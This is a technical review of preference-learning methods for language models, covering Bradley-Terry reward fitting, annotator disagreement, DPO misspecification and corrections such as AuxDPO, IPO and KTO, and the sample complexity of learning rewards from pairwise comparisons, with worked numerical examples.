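Procaccia and colleagues correct for near-copies by giving each response a weight and multiplying each comparison's loss by the weights of both responses. They represent every possible response as a point in space. A response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the data, so two near-copies split one share between them. In the example, A and its copy would together count as much as A did alone, and B would stay first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in the weighted fit from adding a copy can be made as small as one likes by making the copy close enough,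 provided that similar responses have similar value to every annotator.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the method with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the standard fit ranked descriptions of art first, while the weighted fit barely changed.

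Procaccia and colleagues built their dataset to contain duplicates, so the study doesn't show how often duplicates distort real datasets. The weights also depend on the measure of distance between texts. Two responses that differ by the word "not" may be close under that measure, although annotators would value them very differently.

### Can the data separate types of annotators?

A mixture model can represent disagreement that one score hides by fitting a separate set of scores for each type of annotator, but anonymous comparisons often contain too little information to fit one.

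With two responses and two equally common types of annotator, the data show only the overall win rate. Suppose response A wins 70% of the time. Both types may prefer A 70% of the time, giving an average score gap of 0.85. Or one type may prefer A 99% of the time and the other 41%, giving an average gap of 2.1. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any amount of data and any margin, there is a pair of annotators whose average scores the algorithm misses by more than that margin.

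Complete rankings can distinguish populations of annotators that look identical in pooled pairwise data. If half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. One complete ranking from each person would tell these populations apart, because the middle response is always B in the first and always C in the other. Recording who made each comparison would also work, since one consistent person's comparisons of all three pairs amount to a ranking.

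It would be too strong to say that rankings of three always identify a mixture, however. Consider two types who both score B and C equally and differ only in their opinion of A. The mixture has three unknowns, which are the share of the first type and each type's probability of ranking A first. Rankings of three responses supply only two independent numbers, how often A comes first and how often it comes second. These two populations produce identical rankings under Plackett-Luce:

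| | First type | Second type | Average lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% of people, who rank A first 20% of the time | 50% of people, who rank A first 80% of the time | 0.69 |
| Population 2 | 30% of people, who rank A first 8% of the time | 70% of people, who rank A first 68% of the time | 0.49 |

In both populations, A comes first in 50% of rankings, second in 22% and third in 28%, and B and C divide the other places equally. Adding a fourth response that both types score the same as B and C would provide a third independent number, how often A comes third, which would remove this particular obstacle.

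In this example, pairwise comparisons can't determine the unknowns, however many such responses we add. A has the same win rate against each of them, and every other pair splits evenly, so the data still supply one number for three unknowns. Scores that differ more are easier to recover. Two types with separate scores for $n$ responses have $2n - 1$ unknowns, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win rates, so the win rates outnumber the unknowns once there are five responses. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier work did identify mixtures given sufficiently many responses. Such results must exclude special cases like the one above, and a dataset with two responses per prompt has far fewer than five.

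### Does standard training respect majorities after all?

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, although it violates the majority axioms, because most datasets contain at most one judgment of each pair. Every recorded win rate $p_{ij}$ is then 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the share of its rivals that it beat. Ranking by the number of rivals beaten is the Copeland rule, which puts a response that beat every rival first and satisfies all three majority axioms.

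When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their individual judgments with the majority's choice before fitting. In the example where 60% ranked A first, the labels would become A over B, A over C and B over C. A would then win two comparisons, B one and C none, so the fitted scores would follow the majority's order.

The defence is weaker when each label is one annotator's opinion than when it is a majority vote. In the same example, a randomly chosen annotator has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, and a 60% chance of preferring A to C. If different annotators judge the two pairs, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. Standard training follows the recorded labels, but those may not reflect the population. A reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, so it may average the conflicting labels of many similar pairs. It would then be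 fitting fractional win rates again, and its ranking would again follow the Borda count.

Majority labels avoid this if enough people judge each pair. With 101 annotators, the label matches a true 60% majority about 98% of the time, but it costs 101 times as much as a label from one annotator. Majority labels also don't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one, and they would still leave out the Pell Grant.

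Another option is to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a reweighting that guarantees both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Each response still gets a single score, so reweighting can't help with a cycle, where no ranking agrees with every majority.

### More detail can expose more conflict

The arguments so far treat each response as a separate item with its own score. A reward model instead scores a numerical representation of the text, and responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a perfect predictor of the pooled win rates, splits exactly into two parts:

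- **Embedding loss** comes from differences between responses that the representation discards.
- **Agreement cost** comes from preferences that remain visible in the representation but that no single score can fit.

They illustrate this with the symmetric two-thirds cycle. Suppose response A has one feature, B has another and C has both. A representation that records only the first feature can't tell A from C. As a group, A and C win half of their comparisons with B, so the pooled comparisons no longer show the cycle. Equal scores fit them perfectly, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. A representation that records both features separates all three responses and has no embedding loss. But equal scores are still the best fit to the cycle, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

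Dong and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the representation becomes more detailed, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the embedding loss and agreement cost moved in opposite directions as predicted, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

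A more detailed representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the scoring layer is flexible enough to ignore the extra detail and reproduce the earlier scores. In the cycle, that loss stayed the same. If an intermediate level of detail works best, the cause must therefore be limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

The split still helps a developer choose a remedy. A better encoder can reduce the embedding loss, but it can't make conflicting preferences fit one score. Representing those preferences requires more than one number per response, such as a vector or separate scores for different groups of annotators.

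## What changes when the policy is fitted directly, without a reward model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and also assumes that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward as its implicit reward. If no setting does, DPO can reverse preferences or leave the policy worse than it started, even with unlimited clean data. Dropping the reward model also removes an accidental safeguard against extreme policies when one response wins every comparison.

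### The second assumption

DPO replaces the reward with the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference policy. The substitution is exact, but training can only search among policies that the network can produce, so the best policy must be one of them. Statisticians call this condition realisability. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that even deriving the DPO loss requires it.

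A policy that stored a separate probability for every response to every prompt would always meet the condition. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible texts, so it can't set each probability independently. For example, an update that makes one refusal more likely also makes similar refusals more likely.

Two-stage training first fits a reward model, which has to represent the true reward, and then searches for the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons. When the network can't represent the ideal policy, the two methods can produce different policies.

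The same substitution works for rankings. Rafailov and colleagues insert the implicit reward into the Plackett-Luce formula, where every exponential contains the same factor $e^{\beta \log Z(x)}$, which cancels. For a ranking $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from best to worst, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\beta \rho_\pi(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta \rho_\pi(x,y_j)}}.$$

In the sky example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of the optimal policy are 0.92, −0.08 and −2.08. They give the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.62, the same as the true scores of 2, 1 and −1. This version inherits independence of irrelevant alternatives from Plackett-Luce. It also constrains the policy more, because a ranking of $K$ responses fixes $K-1$ score gaps for one prompt, while a pair fixes only one.

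### When the policy can't express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited data minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{ij} \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(\beta\rho_\pi(x,y_i) - \beta\rho_\pi(x,y_j)\big)\Big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is how often the data compare them. If the policy can express the true reward, every predicted win rate can match the true one and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the fit must accept some errors, and the counts decide which ones.

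Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Up to a constant, its implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, so C's implicit reward is always halfway between those of A and B. No value of $\theta$ can reproduce the true ranking, because C's true reward is lower than both of the others.

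Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, so DPO sets $\beta\theta$ to 1, which pushes B's implicit reward down to −1. The policy now implies that A beats B 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. The outcomes for $\beta = 1$ are:

| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
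| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage, true reward learned | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, the best response became rarer and the average reward fell below its starting value. More data wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited judgments that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Nor would better coverage, since the starting policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time.

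A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Gopalan and colleagues argue that real language models are misspecified too, because they have far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs. A perfect fit is therefore unlikely, but the errors may still be small on the responses that matter.

### A correction

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term $\delta(x,y)$ to DPO's implicit reward for each response in the dataset, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. For $n$ pairs, this adds $2n$ parameters, which are needed only during training.

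Unrestricted, these terms could explain all the judgments by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any $\delta$ that would have changed the result of two-stage training. When $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near its starting point, that result depends on the reward only through the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the starting policy's responses. The gradient shows which way the parameters must move to make a response more likely. A term $\delta$ is harmless if

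$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

In the three-response example, the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so $\delta$ is harmless whenever A and B receive the same amount. The true rewards split accordingly:

$$(2,\, 3,\, 1) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (2.5,\, 2.5,\, 1).$$

The policy can express the first part, and $\delta$ absorbs the second. The fit is now perfect for every pair, so the counts no longer affect the solution as long as the data connect all three responses. The policy moves towards B, to $\theta = -0.5/\beta$, which is the two-stage solution for large $\beta$.

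Gopalan and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model scored 25.4%. After training on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback, DPO reached 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The comparison covers only DPO and its variants, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO matches two-stage training in practice, as the theory predicts for large $\beta$.

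### Which model is too weak?

Two-stage training also has a weakness, because the reward model may be unable to express the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the cases where the reward model, the policy, both or neither is too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

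| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

The three-response example belongs in the lower left cell. It would move to the lower right if the reward model had the same restriction as the policy, so that C always scored halfway between A and B. Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage training and DPO perform equally when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, so two-stage training would then fail in the same way as DPO.

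Shi and colleagues think that the policy is more often the weak one, because its target is harder to learn. A reward model reads a finished response and outputs one number. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to convert the reward into a preference for each next token, and the right preference depends on what the reference policy would write afterwards. Suppose one opening word leads to a response with reward 1 half the time and reward 0 otherwise, while another always leads to a reward of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the policy must value the first word at $\log\big((e+1)/2\big) = 0.62$ and the second at 0.5, numbers that a reward model doesn't need to learn.

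They tested the two unequal cases with GPT-2 Large, a model of 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, two-stage training with the true reward beat a version of DPO that collects new responses during training. When they trained only the last block and the output layer of the reward model, DPO did better. Both results match the theory, but the experimenters chose which model to weaken, and we can't tell from the results which cell a modern training run falls into.

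### How much data each method needs

With limited data, even a model that can express the true reward has to estimate it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the resulting errors in a simplified setting. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response, and the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. The suboptimality gap is the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. After $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the gap grows with

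$$\text{two-stage: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The KL penalty also keeps both methods from reaching the highest reward. The shortfall is at most $\beta$ times the divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. A small $\beta$ reduces this shortfall but increases DPO's estimation error, so Nika and colleagues recommend $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO. Its error then becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and DPO needs $d_P/d_R$ times as many comparisons as two-stage training to reach the same error. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the error is 0.01 for two-stage training and 0.1 for DPO, which would need 100 million comparisons to reach 0.01.

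If the dimensions are equal and $\beta$ is fixed, DPO's bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, and Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO performs better with enough data. This conclusion doesn't hold when both methods use the same features. Shi and colleagues note that in such a linear model the reward and the policy share the same parameters, and the two methods have the same sample complexity. For a given $\beta$, both methods then solve the same regression and return the same policy, so DPO's predicted advantage comes from how the bounds were proved. The difference in dimension is the more informative part of the comparison.

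When the reward features can't express the true reward, two-stage training has an extra error that more data doesn't remove. Nika and colleagues show that DPO can shrink its corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows. Their result assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, so it applies to the upper right cell of the table above and doesn't contradict the three-response example.

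Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the dimensions are equal. In a task with two-token responses, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. Because of this sparsity, a reward model can be fitted with a squared error of about $k \log d / n$. The policy's target combines the reward with the reference policy, so it depends on all $d$ features, and no estimator for DPO can do better than about $d/n$. They cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features mattered. With 4,096 features, 5% of which matter, the DPO rate is about 2.4 times the reward model's.

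The advantage is proved for an estimator that must find the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. A practical estimator has a weaker guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only once $n$ reaches roughly $d^2$, where the practical estimator's guarantee is worse than DPO's. However, in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

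### When one response always wins

When one response wins every comparison with another, no finite Bradley-Terry score gap fits the data. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty then has no effect on the policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the winner over the loser by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so an infinite gap gives the loser zero probability for any $\beta$.

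Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which always looks unanimous. Shared parameters reduce the problem when labels on similar prompts disagree, but for every pair, DPO's loss still falls as the gap between the two responses widens.

Two-stage training can have the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which underfits the preference data and so keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty can then still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though developers can still stop training early.

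Azar and colleagues' remedy begins with a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the responses in the data and $\Psi$ is a function that never decreases. If Bradley-Terry holds, setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ gives the same optimum as standard RLHF and DPO. Under this choice, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts nearly six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

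Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(p) = p$, so the policy maximises its plain win rate against $\mu$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most $1/\beta$ at the optimum. In the notation of this comparison, the loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\rho_\pi(x,y_w) - \rho_\pi(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from the case of two equally common responses, one of which always wins. The winner ties with itself and beats the other, so its win rate against $\mu$ is 75%, and the loser's is 25%. Dividing the difference, one half, by $\beta$ gives the target. If the gap grows past the target, the squared loss reduces it, while DPO would keep widening it.

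For two equally common responses, the table shows how much each method multiplies the winner's odds relative to the reference policy:

| Winner's share of judgments | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 80% | 1 million | 20 | 160,000 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 | 330 million |
| 100% | No limit | 148 | 490 million |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because IPO with a quarter of DPO's $\beta$ behaves like DPO when preferences are almost evenly split. IPO imposes a limit, but with a low $\beta$ the limit can be too high to matter.

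IPO doesn't need Bradley-Terry, and its objective still works when preferences form a cycle. But its win rate is an average over the responses in the data, so it depends on the other options, as described in the previous section. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the way responses were sampled and the reference policy.

IPO's fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 148 to 1.

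*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that both losses also fail to control how far each response's probability moves from the reference policy, because they constrain only the ratio between the two. If the probabilities of both responses fall by a factor of 1,000, neither loss changes, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody judged. Viano and colleagues connect this to the fact that a preference alone doesn't show whether both responses are good, in which case the policy should imitate them, or both bad, in which case it should avoid them.

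### Contradictory labels

IPO addresses labels that agree too well. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who developed KTO, examine the opposite case, in which people disagree about the same pair. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels prefer A to B, the rest prefer B to A, and $p$ is above a half. DPO's loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals $p$, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

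If 60% of people prefer A to B and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference policy was more than about 58 times as likely to produce B as A, the trained policy still produces B, the minority's choice, more often. For example, a reference policy that produces A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time produces A 37% of the time after training.

The KL penalty is meant to have this effect, since it makes the optimal policy depend on both the labels and the reference policy. Two-stage training with the same Bradley-Terry reward has the same optimum. If the reference policy were evenly split, the same labels would make the trained policy produce A 98% of the time, which is hard to call a bias towards the minority.

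The claim for KTO is of a different kind. When desirable and undesirable examples have equal weight, 60% of A's labels push its probability up and 40% push it down, while B's labels do the reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a gradient step therefore raises the odds of A against B. For labels on this pair, the push on the log-odds is proportional to

$$(2p - 1)\big[\pi(B)\,s_A + \pi(A)\,s_B\big],$$

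where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the slopes of the logistic value function at the two responses. All of these terms are positive, so the update always points towards the majority's choice.

Both methods raise the odds of A at the start of training, but DPO has a balance point at the odds given above, and KTO's loss has none for this pair. With a 51:49 split, exact KTO training would keep moving towards A, ever more slowly, without settling at a point that preserves the minority's share. The theorem doesn't prove that KTO's final policy favours A, because the slopes shrink as the responses move away from the reference point, and training may stop long before A overtakes B.

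The proof also assumes that A and B are the only possible responses, and that the reference point stays fixed during each step. Ethayarajh and colleagues present the result as evidence that KTO handles intransitive feedback better in the worst case, but intransitivity requires a cycle of preferences, which two responses can't form. They acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

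### Values that preferences don't determine

Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem about KTO's value function, described earlier, implies that the same preferences can occur with different levels of satisfaction. For example, under a logistic value function with its reference point fixed at 0 and $\beta = 1$, two responses with scores of 2 and 1 have values of 0.88 and 0.73, so a person would be satisfied with either. Subtracting 3 from both scores lowers the values to 0.27 and 0.12, so the person would be satisfied with neither. The predicted preference for the higher-scoring response is 73% in both cases, and the optimal policy is the same.

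Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with an AI judge. The theorem only weakly supports that explanation. In those experiments, KTO's labels came from preference pairs, so they contained no more information about satisfaction than the pairs did, and any advantage must come from the loss. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected directly could supply the missing information.

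## How many pairwise comparisons does it take to learn a reward?

For a reward with $d$ adjustable weights, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $d$ and to the inverse square of the error that a developer will accept. It can also grow exponentially with the reward range, the largest difference between the true scores of two responses. When one response nearly always wins, each comparison gives little information about how much higher its score is. Comparing responses of similar quality avoids many of these extra comparisons.

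### The information in one comparison

Suppose response A scores $g$ higher than response B, so that raters prefer A with probability $p = \sigma(g)$. Under Bradley-Terry, the Fisher information, a measure of how much one comparison tells us about $g$, is $p(1-p)$. After $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimate of $g$ is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about $4/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ comparisons.

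| True gap | A's win rate | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

Because $1/\big(p(1-p)\big) = 2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}$, each extra point of gap eventually multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. At a gap of 10, raters prefer B about once in 22,000 comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons A has probably won every time, and we can't tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

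A developer often doesn't need to know a large gap precisely. A few straight wins suggest that response A is better than B. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces B 0.7% of the time if the gap is 5 and 0.005% of the time if it is 10. The difficulty of estimating large gaps matters when raters have compared two good responses only with a bad one. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 10, 8 and 0. If raters compare A with B directly, about 10 judgments estimate the gap with a standard error of 1. If they compare A and B only with C, the same precision takes about 41,000 judgments.

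Intermediate responses help for the same reason. To measure the gap of 10 between A and C, raters could compare neighbours in a chain of responses with scores of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. This takes about 900 comparisons in total to reach a standard error of 0.5, instead of about 88,000 when comparing A and C directly. The saving relies on Bradley-Terry's assumption that gaps add up.

### A bound for linear rewards

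A reward model doesn't estimate each gap separately, because all responses share its weights. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest version, a reward $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features, such as the output of a language model without its last layer, and $\theta$ contains the weights. They prove that the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

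$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}}.$$

The true weights are $\theta^*$, the number of comparisons is $n$, and $C$ is a constant. $R$ is the largest score gap the model allows, which Zhu and colleagues derive from limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. So $\gamma$ is the information $p(1-p)$ in the most lopsided comparison possible. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. The formula assumes the comparisons determine all the weights; otherwise, the bound includes a small extra term.

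With 4,096 features and a million comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.064. Ignoring $C$ and $\delta$, the bound is 0.61 for a range of 2. For a range of 5 it is 9.6, which is larger than the range, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound also grows faster than the counts in the table above. It is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, while the number of comparisons needed to measure a single gap is proportional to $1/\gamma$. As the gap increases from 0 to 10, the required number of comparisons rises by a factor of 30 million under the bound and 5,500 in the direct calculation.

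### An accurate reward can still give a bad policy

A reward estimate can have a small average error over the dataset but a large error on a response that rarely appears in it. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with only four responses, a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated score, loses at least 0.1 reward on average for every number of comparisons $n > 1$.

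For example, suppose A has a score of 1, and B and C have scores of 0. Raters compare A with B $n-1$ times but compare C with B only once. C wins that comparison half the time, and maximum likelihood then gives C the highest score the model allows. If that is above A's score, the greedy policy picks C and loses 1 point. Its average loss stays at about 0.5 however often raters compare A with B, although the average error over the dataset falls towards zero.

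The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each response by the lowest score that the data make plausible. After 100 comparisons with B, the lowest plausible value of A's lead is about 0.56. C's single win is compatible with a score as low as −3.7, at which C would still win 2.5% of the time. A pessimist therefore picks A. Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole policies:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood.
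2. Take every weight vector that lies within the error bound of $\hat\theta$.
3. Rate each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these vectors gives it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

In the four-response problem, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In general, its loss is at most the error bound above multiplied by

$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\big\|.$$

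This factor measures how well the compared pairs cover the responses of the best policy $\pi^*$, so partial coverage is enough. The vector $v$ removes features that comparisons can't measure. Comparing two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ gives no information about the first feature, and with $v = 0$ the factor grows without limit. Setting $v = (1,0)$ subtracts the shared feature and reduces the factor to 1.

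Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ is a limit on the coverage factor. Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on the number of features, the number of comparisons and coverage. But this lower bound doesn't grow with the reward range, so it doesn't show that the exponential factor is necessary.

Steps 2 and 3 are impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty serves as a rough substitute. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not uncertainty about the reward, so it works as pessimism only if raters judged responses similar to those the reference policy generates.

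### Choosing the opponent during training

In each round of online training, people compare new responses from the policy. Theorists evaluate such methods by regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with the best policy.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that in all earlier guarantees for online training under Bradley-Terry, the number of comparisons required grows exponentially with the reward range. The proofs bound the error in predicted win rates, then convert it into an error in rewards by dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which is again $p(1-p)$. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem also affects training itself. Many methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Once the current policy wins nearly every time, the comparisons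 no longer show which of its own responses are best.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent in stages:

1. The reference policy is the first opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, the current policy and the opponent each answer a prompt, and a person picks the better answer. The developer refits the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for its predicted win rate against the opponent. The bonus encourages the policy to try responses that might win.
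3. A mixture of the policies from these rounds becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats for about $R$ stages.

While the opponent is far behind the best response, a policy with nearly the best possible win rate must beat the opponent clearly, so each stage raises the reward by a roughly constant amount. Once the opponent is good, win rates become informative about rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ leads $y'$ by at most 1, then

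$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The factor $20R$ replaces an exponential one. SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR^7/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, times logarithmic terms, to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that also measures regret in win rates to avoid the exponential factor.

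A polynomial bound can still be large. At a range of 10, $R^7$ is 10 million while $e^R$ is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only above a range of about 21, or about 6.6 if the earlier bound grows as $e^{2R}$. The theorem also assumes that win rates are a linear function of $d$ features of each pair. A reward that needs few features may need many more once the logistic function turns it into win rates. Chen and colleagues extend the proof beyond linear win rates, but the bound then depends on another measure of complexity.

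Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters. On unseen prompts from the same source, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method with a bonus based on rewards, and 72.4% for online DPO. In all three methods, the same policy wrote both responses, and only the bonus differed. The experiment therefore tests the bonus but not the staged opponents. It also doesn't vary the reward range.

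A separate experiment did vary the opponent. After three rounds of online DPO, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when the current policy wrote both responses in each training pair, and 89.4% when the starting model wrote one of them. Chen and colleagues report that the first method also had a much larger advantage in average reward. Their table shows the reverse, with −2.63 for the first method and −0.02 for the second. The two values were probably swapped by mistake, because −0.02 matches their main result for the first method.

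### Is the exponential cost real?

Two groups that proved different results also describe the exponential dependence differently. Chen and colleagues call it "a real limitation of existing algorithms", while Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, call it "not inherent but rather an artifact of loose analysis".

Chen and colleagues support their claim with the argument about slopes and the experiment on opponents, but they don't prove that any earlier algorithm must be slow. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives such a proof for two ways of choosing the responses.

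One way to collect comparisons is to have the current policy write both responses, as the VPO algorithm does. Li and Yan give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. VPO adds a bonus for responses that might score far above a fixed baseline, which here consists mostly of the best response. If VPO hasn't yet tried that response, the bonus pushes the policy towards the other two. Raters then compare those two, so their choices give no information about how either compares with the best. There is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for $e^{R/\beta}/2$ rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

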